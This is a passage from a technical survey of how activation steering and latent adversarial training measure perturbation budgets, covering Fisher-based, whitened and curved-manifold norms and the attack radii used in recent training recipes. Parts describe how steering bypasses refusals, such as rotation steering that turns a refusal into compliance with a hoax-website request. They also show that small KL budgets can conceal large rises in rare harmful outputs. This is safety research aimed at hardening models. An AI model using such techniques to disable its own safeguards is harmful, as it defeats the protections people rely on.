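The first is regularisation. Wang and colleagues invert G + αI, where α is the median positive eigenvalue of G. Each eigenvalue measures the output's sensitivity along one of G's eigenvectors. Because α scales with the eigenvalues, the resulting direction doesn't depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten, for example, would divide both the eigenvalues and α by a hundred.

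The second is a fixed share of the concept direction. Let q̂ be q scaled to length 1, and let u be the part of the regularised solution perpendicular to q, also scaled to length 1. FishBack moves along

c·q̂ + √(1 − c²)·u

with c = 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and c = 0.5 on the two larger models. Without a fixed share, a very uneven G can produce a direction that hardly moves the concept at all, and the steps needed to reach the target become impractically long. Even with it, the same first-order change in the concept takes a step 3.3 times as long as a step along q on GPT-2 Small, and twice as long on the larger models. FishBack accepts extra Euclidean length in exchange for less disturbance to the rest of the output.

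Fixing the share makes the step differ from the closed-form solution, bringing it closer to q in some cases and moving it further away in others. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the median cosine between q and the solution was 0.13, so a share of 0.3 pulled the step towards q. On the larger models the cosine was between 0.68 and 0.87, so a share of 0.5 turned the step further from q than the solution was. The experiments therefore test a variant of the optimal direction, which may do better or worse than the original.

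FishBack takes 30 steps and updates the direction at each one. On GPT-2 Small it recomputes G exactly. On the larger models it keeps the Jacobian from the starting point and solves for the direction within the span of the 50 or so directions to which the output is most sensitive.

### How uneven G is, and how much the correction helps

If the output responded equally to every direction, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues found that on GPT-2 Small, the closest multiple of the identity differed from G by more than 97% of G's size at every layer they tested. They also computed an effective rank, which would be 768 if all directions affected the output equally and 1 if only one did. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, or 2% to 17% of the dimension. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although that calculation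 covers only the most sensitive directions.

FishBack's Euclidean version ignores this unevenness and moves straight along q, which causes more off-target change. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions on GPT-2 Small and the two larger models. The table shows the Euclidean version's off-target KL divergence divided by FishBack's when both bring the concept to the same probability.

| Model | Layers | Median ratio | Middle half of cases | FishBack lower in | Pairs compared |
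|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 1.30 | 1.03–1.82 | 80% | 366 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16 | 1.79 | 0.90–5.13 | 70% | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18 | 2.45 | 1.38–4.84 | 87% | 165 |

The figure for Qwen comes from a minority of the attempts, because a pair counts only if both versions succeed. The Euclidean version reached only 36% of its targets at layer 6 and 23% at layer 18, compared with 75% and 68% for FishBack.

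At the deepest layers tested on the larger models, about three-quarters of the way through, the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more even G, which leaves less to correct. This explanation fits Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue fell from 120,000 at layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. It fits Llama poorly, because the ratio was nearly the same at layer 16 (4,000), where FishBack still helped, and layer 24 (3,900), where it mostly did not. On GPT-2 Small, the advantage was most consistent at the deepest layer.

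The evidence that the Jacobian matters is clearer. When Wang and colleagues used H unchanged at inner layers, as if each were the last layer, off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as with G on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen. On both larger models, correcting the step with H barely turned it away from q, the Euclidean direction.

### Verb forms, filtered contexts and longer text

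These results all concern three changes to English verbs, which turn a verb like "run" into "runs", "running" or "ran". The method suits these changes because their tokens come in pairs and a single prediction shows whether steering worked, neither of which is true of honesty or refusal.

The contexts are also unusual. Wang and colleagues kept a position only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all forms of the listed verbs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. Fewer than 1% of the sequences they scanned qualified. Going by Park and colleagues' observation, Euclidean steering should leak relatively little in such contexts, so the benefit of G might be larger in ordinary text, where nobody has measured it.

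The filter also causes a problem for the measure of side effects. Off-target KL compares predictions over the tokens outside the verb list, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. It ignores probability that moves from "run" to "build", or between the listed verbs and all other tokens. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the listed verbs carry little probability in their contexts, but the filter guarantees that they carry at least 70%. The ratios in the table therefore describe changes within the remaining 30% or less.

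Steering also affects later tokens, because each changed token becomes part of the model's input. Entesari and colleagues applied a Fisher penalty to whole answers of up to 512 tokens, adding a separate vector at each position just before the logits. They prove that for very small vectors, a penalty computed from the original model's predictions has nearly the same gradient as the KL divergence of the full answer. In a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the best answers found under the Fisher penalty had an average reward-model score of 9.60, compared with 8.39 under a Euclidean penalty. However, the total KL divergence was 47.5 nats with the Fisher penalty and 0.92 with the Euclidean one, so the scores don't show which penalty is better at equal KL divergence.

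The remaining limit is compute. On an 8-billion-parameter model, FishBack needs the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes per case before its first step. That may be acceptable for a single prediction, but a LAT adversary that repeated this for every training example would use far more compute on the norm than on its usual 8 or 16 gradient steps.

### Directions that cost almost nothing

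An output-sensitivity ball extends furthest in the directions that affect the output least. In GPT-2 Small, without regularisation, the ball's longest axis is between 7,000 and 10,000 times as long as its shortest.

Wang and colleagues prove that errors along flat directions, which have tiny eigenvalues, add almost nothing to the estimated output change. They use this to explain why crude steering vectors can work acceptably. But a budget weighted by effect on the output therefore barely limits movement along these directions, so it cannot keep activations plausible on its own, as with the third component in the earlier worked example.

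When a model's prediction is confident, small perturbations in every direction have less effect on the output, so the budget allows larger ones. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, changing the difference between their logits by s produces a variance of 0.25s². At 99% and 1%, the variance is only 0.0099s², so the ball extends about five times as far. LAT often starts from such predictions, because a model with ordinary safety training refuses most harmful requests with near certainty.

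FishBack has two partial safeguards. The constant α makes movement in every direction count toward the budget, and on the larger models the search is limited to the most sensitive directions. But neither safeguard compares the steered activation with natural ones, and increasing α makes the norm closer to Euclidean.

### When the budget forbids the attack

Limiting total output change does not conflict with the goal of steering, because the user fixes the desired change and the norm only selects the perturbation that achieves it with the least total change. Wang and colleagues prove that this perturbation also causes the least unintended change under an idealised condition, in which the concept varies independently of the rest of the prediction.

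A LAT adversary exists to change the output. If a model refuses with a probability of 99% and the adversary wants to reduce this to 1%, the KL divergence is at least

0.99·ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

even if nothing else about the prediction changes. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, allow about 0.1 nats when they limit the side effects of steering. With that budget, the probability of refusal could not fall below 87%.

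A general limit follows from the variance formula. To first order, a perturbation changes ln p(y), the log-probability of token y, by the difference between that token's logit shift and the weighted average shift. The variance is a sum with one term for each token, and the term for y is p(y) times the square of this difference. Since a budget of K nats caps the whole sum at 2K, it also caps each term:

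|Δ ln p(y)| ≤ √(2K / p(y))

With a KL budget of K = 0.1 nats and p(y) = 0.99, an initial bound on the change in log-probability is 0.45. Logit shifts must also balance around their average, which multiplies the bound by √(1 − p(y)) and reduces it to 0.045. The bound is much looser for rare tokens. At p(y) = 0.01 it is 4.5, which is too large for a first-order formula to be reliable. The exact calculation shows that the same budget can raise a probability of 1% to about 13%, or 0.01% to almost 10%. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that steering has not made a rare, harmful answer much more common.

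Neither the layer nor the network's weights appear in the bound. So if developers recompute G during training, making the model's later layers less sensitive has little benefit, as with the logistic classifier earlier. Fixing G at its value in the original model would avoid this problem, but G would become less accurate as training continued.

The quadratic estimate can also differ greatly from the KL divergence it approximates. Reducing refusal from 99% to 1% by changing a single difference between logits requires a shift of 9.2. The estimate for that shift is ½ × 0.0099 × 9.2² = 0.42 nats, less than a tenth of the true 4.5. A developer who enforces a budget of 0.5 nats through G would therefore permit an attack that measuring the KL divergence directly would rule out. Direct measurement also takes less computation in LAT, which already runs the perturbed model at every step and would need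 only one extra pass for the original prediction.

Nobody appears to have published a LAT experiment that limits the perturbation by Fisher length or KL divergence, so these arguments remain untested. Related methods use KL divergence in other ways. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies a KL penalty to the defended model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) uses a KL ball around the distribution of training data to determine how much weight each adversarial example receives.

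### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses KL divergence as the adversary's objective rather than as the budget. Miyato and colleagues introduced the method for classifiers in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). The adversary tries to maximise the divergence between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed inputs, while a Euclidean ball limits the perturbation. Training then penalises the resulting divergence. Because the prediction on the original input replaces the correct label, VAT can also learn from unlabelled data.

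The gradient of this objective is zero at zero perturbation, so VAT uses a second-order approximation, which *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) writes out. VAT then finds the most sensitive direction by power iteration. It starts with a random direction, computes the gradient a short distance along it, and takes that gradient as the new direction. Each repetition brings the direction closer to the top eigenvector. According to *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019), one round is enough in practice.

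*Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) computes the perturbation in a latent space, so the resulting examples need not lie close to the original input. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix directly for image classifiers, to avoid what they call pseudo-attacks, which raise the loss but leave the model's top answer unchanged. For a classifier with 10 classes, they replace the Fisher matrix, which has a row for every pixel value, with a 10 by 10 matrix. This would not help with a language model, whose vocabulary usually has many times more entries than its activations have dimensions. Their perturbation has a fixed size, so Fisher information again determines its direction but not its budget.

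Applied to activations, VAT would push along the directions that FishBack weights most heavily. This removes the conflict between budget and attack, and the fixed Euclidean length prevents very large steps along flat directions. But the perturbation that changes the output most may not be a harmful one. It might turn a refusal into nonsense, and the second-order formula gives a perturbation and its opposite the same divergence, even if one makes refusal more likely. VAT is closer to untargeted LAT than to targeted LAT. Its Euclidean radius still needs tuning for each model and layer.

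### Measuring the change somewhere else

An output-based budget can allow the attack by leaving the intended change out of the measurement. Off-target KL does this for verb forms by dropping the listed verbs. This is harder for refusal because "Sure" and "I'm sorry" lead to different continuations, so almost every later token would count as off-target.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) selects tokens for the opposite purpose. It isolates the part of the KL divergence that comes from tokens typical of refusals, and uses it to stop steering vectors from weakening a model's safety training. This part works as a training signal but would make a strange budget, because it is negative when the perturbation makes those tokens more likely. Some large perturbations would therefore have a negative size.

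Measuring the divergence on unrelated prompts avoids having to choose tokens. Luo and colleagues add each steering vector to a set of neutral prompts and adjust its coefficient until the average KL divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. They then use different prompts to measure each vector's effect on the target behaviour. For small steps, the effect at a given budget K is √(2K) times the alignment between the steering direction and the gradient of the behaviour, with both measured in the Fisher geometry.

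Such a budget still allows large intended effects. In Qwen3-14B, a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised a score for the desired answers by 4.23. At the same KL divergence on neutral text, 95% of random directions raised the score by less than 2.35, and 95% of directions within the activations' first eight principal components raised it by less than 3.84. The gap between these two groups is further evidence that directions in which activations naturally vary affect behaviour more, even after correcting for the effect on neutral text.

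Neutral prompts can miss damage that appears only in other contexts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use Wikipedia sentences as neutral prompts and warn that equal divergence on them need not mean equal disruption of a particular task. In LAT, the adversary usually finds a separate perturbation for each prompt and each token position, so it is also unclear what adding that perturbation to another prompt of a different length would measure.

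*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) implements the attack as a change in the network's weights. The first third of the layers is trained to restore harmful outputs that the defence has suppressed, and the middle third is trained to block them again. Because the attacking layers process every prompt, their effect on benign instructions is well defined, and a KL penalty discourages changes to the model's outputs on those instructions. This is the closest published method to an output-based limit on a latent adversary. The defence blocked over 99% of one type of jailbreak and removed a backdoor that made a model write insecure code.

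Those results are weak evidence about which norm to choose, because Easley and Farquhar also changed how gradients flow during training, their main comparisons do not include LAT, and the KL term is one of several penalties rather than a fixed limit. Their tests of attacks on input embeddings are more informative. Easley and Farquhar considered limiting these attacks geometrically, but found that successful ones left the embeddings' lengths and directions almost unchanged. A limit on relative length or angle would have had to be extremely tight to stop any of them.

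### Adding a whitened term

None of these measurements prevents a perturbation from moving far along a flat direction. A whitened term does, by charging for distance from the natural spread as well as for effect on the output:

M = G + γΣ⁻¹

In the earlier three-component example, the perturbation chosen under the norm based on G alone moved the third component by about 30 standard deviations and had an estimated effect on the output of 0.00045 nats. With γ = 0.001, the chosen perturbation becomes (2.70, 0.03, 0.27). It moves the third component by 2.7 standard deviations, and its estimated effect on the output is 0.037 nats, about 80 times the effect under G alone but a fourteenth of the 0.505 nats under the Euclidean norm.

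Sadeghi and Becker's experiment can serve as a test of a similar mixture, although they did not design it as one. They steered with directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, and λ is a number they varied. If the gradient of the concept is the ideal linear probe Σ⁻¹v, these are the directions that the general formula gives for M = I + λΣ⁻¹, a Euclidean norm with a whitened term. As λ grows, the norm goes from nearly Euclidean to nearly whitened, and the direction moves from close to the probe to close to v.

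At equal KL divergence on neutral text, the best steering directions lay closer to v than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A substantial whitened term therefore helped, but the best amount was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than v itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the steering prompts matched the texts used to derive the direction.

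For LAT, adding the whitened term Σ⁻¹ to G raises the earlier concern about dormant behaviour again, because movement along rarely used directions once more uses a lot of the budget. It also can't bring the forbidden attack back within the budget, since the added term can only shrink the ball of allowed perturbations. A LAT budget that combines the two norms would still have to measure output change on something other than the answer under attack.

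## Where a single norm falls short: curved activation spaces

All the whitened budgets above summarise the natural spread of activations with a single covariance matrix Σ. This works poorly if natural activations lie along a curve, because the directions in which they vary change along the curve.

### One norm, a norm at each point, and the length of a path

There are three ways to measure a change in an activation:

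- A single norm uses the same matrix M everywhere, so a perturbation δ has the same size wherever it starts.
- A point-dependent norm uses a matrix M(h) that changes with the activation h. The relative norm is a simple case. The output-sensitivity norm is another, because the Jacobian depends on h.
- A path length adds up many small steps, each measured with the norm at the point where it starts.

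For a path π(t) that runs from one activation at t = 0 to another at t = 1, the length is

L = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ M(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

where π′(t) is the path's velocity. The shortest path is called a geodesic. It is a straight line if M is the same everywhere, and usually a curve if M varies.

Suppose activations for the days of the week lie evenly on a ring of radius 10, centred on the origin. Two opposite points are 20 apart in a straight line and 31.4 apart around the ring. The straight line passes through the centre, where there are no natural activations.

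A single covariance matrix doesn't represent this gap. The two components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 50, so Σ is 50 times the identity matrix. The whitened norm is then Euclidean length divided by 7.07, which makes a step towards the centre count as just as natural as a step of the same length along the ring. A Mahalanobis limit around the mean is even more misleading, because the empty centre has a distance of 0 and every real activation has a distance of 1.41.

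A covariance matrix estimated from each activation's neighbours avoids the problem. Near (10, 0), activations differ mostly in the second component, and near (0, 10) mostly in the first. The local estimate is enough for small perturbations, because a straight step of length 1 along the ring's tangent ends only 0.05 from the ring. A step of length 10 ends 4.1 away, so longer moves need a curved path. If each unit of length is weighted by 1 on the ring and 5 elsewhere, the straight line between opposite points has a weighted length of 100, and the route around the ring has a weighted length of 31.4.

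Curvature can also make a concept easy to read but hard to steer. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, (t, cos t, sin t). A linear probe can read t exactly from the first component. But adding (π, 0, 0) to the activation for t = 0 gives (π, 1, 0), while the natural activation for t = π is (π, −1, 0), on the opposite side of the helix.

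### Manifold Steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. The researchers asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and studied the last token's activation at layer 28.

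They compared three geometries, each defined by a choice of M(h):

- The flat geometry uses the identity matrix, as a Euclidean budget does.
- The density geometry uses the identity matrix divided by αp(h) + β, where p(h) measures how common activations like h are, and α and β are constants. Movement is cheap where natural activations are dense.
- The pullback geometry uses JᵀgJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output distribution and g measures distance between distributions. Wang and colleagues use a similar matrix in FishBack, but for the full vocabulary. Here the outputs are the possible answers plus one category for all other tokens.

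Wurgaft and colleagues approximated the last two geometries with fitted curves. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the average output distributions. To find an output-derived path, they started from a straight line between two activations and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the second curve.

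In the table, the two correlation columns show how well distances along the output curve correlate with distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The R² columns show how closely the output-derived path and the straight line follow the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | R², output-derived path | R², straight line |
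|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The activation-derived and output-derived geometries matched each other clearly better than either matched the flat one, although the match for ages was loose. The correlations also held for two-dimensional concepts. When the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, the correlation was 0.99 along the fitted surface and 0.90 along a straight line.

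The evidence that following the curve improves steering is weaker. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring days in order, whereas along the straight line it jumped between distant days. By their measure, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones. But the straight-line method replaced the entire activation, while the curved method replaced only its 64 leading components and left the rest unchanged.

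*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) restricted both methods to 64 components on the same four tasks, and the advantage largely disappeared. On weekdays, the average departure from natural outputs was 0.101 for both. The curve did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. On weekdays and letters, both methods often failed to make the target the top answer, so their outputs may have stayed natural partly because they changed so little. On months and ages, both methods always did make the target the top answer, although its probability was only 13–14%.

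### Would the two budgets choose similar perturbations?

The agreement in the table doesn't imply that whitened and output-sensitivity budgets would lead to similar perturbations, because the experiments compared paths between two fixed activations, whereas a budget limits movement from one activation in any direction.

A step along the weekday ring changes the model's answer, so it is long under an output-sensitivity norm but short under a norm based on nearby natural activations. Steps in directions that hardly vary on real text and barely affect the output, as in the earlier three-component example, are short under the first norm and long under the second. The two norms can give the same route from Monday to Thursday, since any route has to change the answer, and still rank small perturbations in opposite orders.

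The density geometry also differs from a whitened norm because its metric at each point is the identity matrix multiplied by a single number, so its ball is round. A small perturbation therefore has the same direction as under the Euclidean norm, and only its maximum length changes.

The search for output-derived paths was more constrained than an ordinary output-sensitivity budget. It could change only 32 principal components, which excluded most of the directions that barely affect the output. On every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues also penalised unusual activation lengths to stop the search from taking shortcuts through very long activations. The R² also ignores departures from the curve in directions that the curve itself hardly uses.

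In a small video model that predicts the motion of a car in a valley, the path also depended on the target outputs. Output-derived paths stayed close to the activation curve when their targets were natural outputs, but left it when the target was the shortest route through all possible output distributions. An output-sensitivity norm is more like the second case, because it does not distinguish natural outputs from unnatural ones. The results therefore give little reason to expect the two budgets to be interchangeable.

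### Curveball Steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, studied less orderly concepts, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). To measure curvature, they trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they computed

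distortion = geodesic distance / straight-line distance

In a flat space with matching units, this ratio is 1. On the ring, it reaches its maximum of 1.57 for opposite points. Raval and colleagues report many ratios well above 1, with clear differences between four concepts, and conclude that the activation spaces are curved.

However, the ratio compares distances in different units. The geodesic distance is in units of the reconstructed activations, while the straight-line distance is in units of the codes. If a decoder multiplied every code by 5, the space would be flat but the ratio would still be 5. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard scale, whatever the scale of the activations, so large ratios may partly reflect the difference in units. Dividing the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations would fix this.

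Their steering method uses kernel PCA, which is PCA on an expanded set of features that includes products of the activation's components. This can detect the gap in the ring: x² + y² equals 100 everywhere on the ring and 0 at its centre. The method has four steps:

1. Map the activation to 20 coordinates in the expanded space.
2. Add a multiple of the difference between the average coordinates with and without the behaviour.
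3. Find an activation that approximately matches the new coordinates.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates did not capture.

A straight step in the expanded space becomes a curved one in activation space, and its length and direction depend on where it starts. The table compares this method with adding a fixed vector. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge.

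| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
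| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. It usually did better on multiple-choice behaviours, but on Llama it did worse on three of the four traits in open-ended text. The comparison does not hold the budget fixed, because the behaviour scores are the best over a range of coefficients, and the same coefficient gives steps of different lengths in the two methods. The linear effects on Phi may be very small because the linear steps were too short.

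Raval and colleagues also tested artificial data on spheres, where they could set the curvature. The two methods performed similarly on nearly flat data. On the most curved data, Curveball's steered points stayed about three times closer to the surface. These results support the reasoning behind Curveball, but they don't show how curved real activations are.

### Rotation as a simple case

Rotation methods use a curved surface of known shape, a sphere around the origin. *Angular Steering* picks a plane that contains the concept direction and turns the activation within it. If p is the part of h in the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the update is

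h → h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The target angle θ sets the steering strength. For h = (3, 4, 12), with the first two components as the plane and θ = 90°, the rotation gives (0, 5, 12). The activation's length stays 13, and the perturbation has length 3.16. No rotation can move an activation by more than 2‖p‖, where p is its projection onto the plane. That limit is 10 here, so the method has a built-in Euclidean budget that depends on the activation.

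When Vu and Nguyen, who developed the method, asked Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website, it refused at 20°, only described such a site at 100°, and complied at 200°. *Selective Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of rotation and adds a rule for choosing layers. But the method sends every activation to the same angle within the plane, whatever the input. According to *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), this works for refusal but is too crude for sycophancy, where the average gain was only 2.2 percentage points.

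Preserving length also doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Rotation keeps an activation exactly on the weekday ring if the ring lies in the plane of rotation and is centred on the origin. If the ring is centred at (50, 0) instead, rotating the ring point (60, 0) by 90° gives (0, 60), which is about 68 away from the nearest point on the ring.

### How much depends on the fitted surface

Fitting a curve through seven weekday averages requires many choices by the researcher. Wurgaft and colleagues decided in advance whether each curve should close into a loop, and the spline determines its shape between averages. The weekday curve is based on only 49 prompts. Oozeer and colleagues explicitly claim only that a useful approximation exists, not that a true smooth surface does. One surface may not be enough for general text; *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites proposals that activations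 are sums of several low-dimensional surfaces.

The clearest evidence comes from concepts with a natural order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution, which varies along a single scale, from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line made the predicted distribution too wide, while following the curve in activation space preserved the distribution's shape. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work.

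Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested concepts without an obvious order. They gave three models about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They used distances between these averages to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
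|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Whitened, one covariance matrix | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path length, Euclidean steps | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path length, locally whitened steps | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

A single covariance matrix accounted for 36–44% of the total improvement over Euclidean distance, and paths and local whitening accounted for the rest. The total gain was 11–12 points for the quarter of pairs whose path was longest relative to the straight line, but 1–1.5 points for the quarter with the straightest paths. Curvature therefore seems to matter beyond cyclic concepts, though more for some pairs than others. LAT perturbs individual activations, but averaging over 40 questions removes most of the variation between them.

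### Curved budgets in latent adversarial training

The LAT objective allows perturbation sets other than a Euclidean ball. He and colleagues write the inner problem as a search over a "neighborhood" of the activation, which could be a patch of a curved surface. The difficulty is the projection in each PGD step. Projecting onto a Euclidean ball takes one multiplication, but projecting onto a curved surface requires a model of that surface at every attacked layer, for all the prompts used in training. The surface would also shift as training changed the weights.

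*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) does something similar for images, pulling each step of an attack back towards natural images. The versions that need the least compute rescale the image or reduce its colour precision, while the strongest use a diffusion model and need much more. For activations, a low-compute equivalent would be to keep only the leading principal components, but this projects onto a flat subspace and loses the curvature.

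The steering methods give an idea of how much compute a curved geometry requires. Curveball compares every activation it steers with up to 2,000 stored training activations. Oozeer and colleagues needed about three GPU-minutes to find one path under the exact output-derived geometry, even though only about three layers remained after the steered one. LAT would have to repeat such work for every training example, often at earlier layers.

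A whitened norm that varies from point to point is more practical, because it can measure small perturbations without computing a path. It would require a local covariance matrix for each activation, estimated from similar prompts and updated occasionally during training. But like any whitened budget, it would allow the adversary only small perturbations in the rarely used directions where dormant failures may lie.

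## Attack strength and what latent adversarial training gains from it

Almost all published LAT recipes use a Euclidean ball, and researchers usually choose its radius by trial. The strength of the adversary also depends on how many tokens and layers it perturbs and how thoroughly it searches the ball, so two recipes with the same radius can train a model against very different attacks.

### Radii in recent recipes

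The table below lists radii from three 2026 papers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* introduces latent personality alignment (LPA), a form of LAT that trains a model to disagree with 66 undesirable descriptions of itself, such as "I insult people". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses LAT to stop models from repeating private text. He et al. trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews are positive, and searched for each model's best layer and radius.

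| Task | Model | Layers perturbed | Radius ε | Adversary's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality statements (LPA) | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | 16 |
| Private text | Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Private text | Gemma-2-9B | 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Private text | OLMo-2-7B | 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 | 8 |
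| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Film reviews | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

The researchers ran a separate search for each model only when choosing the film-review radii. For LPA, they took the radius that suited Qwen3-8B and used it unchanged for the other two models. Typical activation lengths can differ between models by a factor of 45, so the same radius does not necessarily make the attack equally strong on each model.

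It is also unclear whether these limits apply to each token separately or to the whole sequence. In He and colleagues' formula, δ covers all the perturbed tokens at once, so a literal reading limits the total length. But code can just as easily rescale each token's vector separately, and the phrase "L2 ball" fits both. He and colleagues perturb the last 20 tokens. With ε = 1.0, a per-token limit allows a total length of up to 4.5, while a limit on the total allows 0.22 per token if the perturbation is spread evenly.

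The number and size of the adversary's steps also affect the strength of the attack. In the film-review experiments, each step has length ε/5, so eight steps can cover 1.6ε, enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge. The private-text recipe takes eight steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If its optimiser is Adam, which moves each component by roughly the learning rate at every step, no component would change by much more than 0.008. For an activation with 4,096 components, the total change would have a length of about 0.5, a quarter of the stated radius of 2.0. If the limit applies to each token, the adversary would then never reach the edge unless it started close to it, and the radius would have little effect on the strength of the attack.

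The layer matters too. LPA applies ε = 6 to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. He and colleagues use a radius of 0.05 for a comparison method that attacks only the embeddings of other models.

The best radius may also depend on how much training can change the model. The low-rank version of LAT from He et al. trains less than 0.03% as many parameters as full LAT. With the same Llama model, attacked layer and tokens, they used a radius of 0.5 for the low-rank version and 1.0 for full LAT. For Pythia, they used 0.2 for the low-rank version and 0.5 for full LAT. The low-rank version also computes its attacks on a pruned copy of the model, so its limited capacity may not be the only reason for the smaller radii.

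### What a larger radius does

The LPA sweep is the clearest test of the radius. Robustness improved little beyond ε = 1, and the researchers chose ε = 6, well into the flat part of the curve, so that the results would not depend on the exact value.

The flat part has two possible explanations. The model may already have learned all it can from this adversary, or the adversary may be unable to use the larger radius. If 16 steps move δ by only about 1, radii of 2 and 6 produce the same attacks. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reporting the final length of δ as well as the limit.

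The LPA sweep measured attack success but not capability at each radius, so a large radius may still reduce capability. Capability loss also depends on the length of training. At ε = 6, Qwen3-8B began to lose capability after 30 training steps. Eight steps left Mistral-7B's score on the knowledge test MMLU at 0.61 but lowered its score on Lambada, a word-prediction test, from 0.68 to 0.59.

Comparisons between layers can also confuse the effect of depth with that of attack strength. With the same radius at every layer, LPA reduced attack success most when it perturbed a middle layer, between 8 and 16. But activation norms usually grow with depth, so a fixed radius makes the adversary relatively weaker in later layers. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in a text classifier by using a relative budget, and layer 3 of 24 gave the best results.

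Casper and colleagues also describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. They had no principled way to choose the radius, so they trained models at several radii and plotted each model's robustness against its ordinary performance, which gives the kind of trade-off curve described earlier.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

Under a Euclidean budget, the strongest perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss, as the earlier formula gives. A random direction in D dimensions is nearly at right angles to g, so a random perturbation of the same length typically changes the loss by only

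ε‖g‖ / √D

and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. For 20 tokens with 4,096 components each, D is 81,920 and √D is 286. A random perturbation would therefore have to be almost 300 times as long to have the same typical effect. This estimate holds only for small steps.

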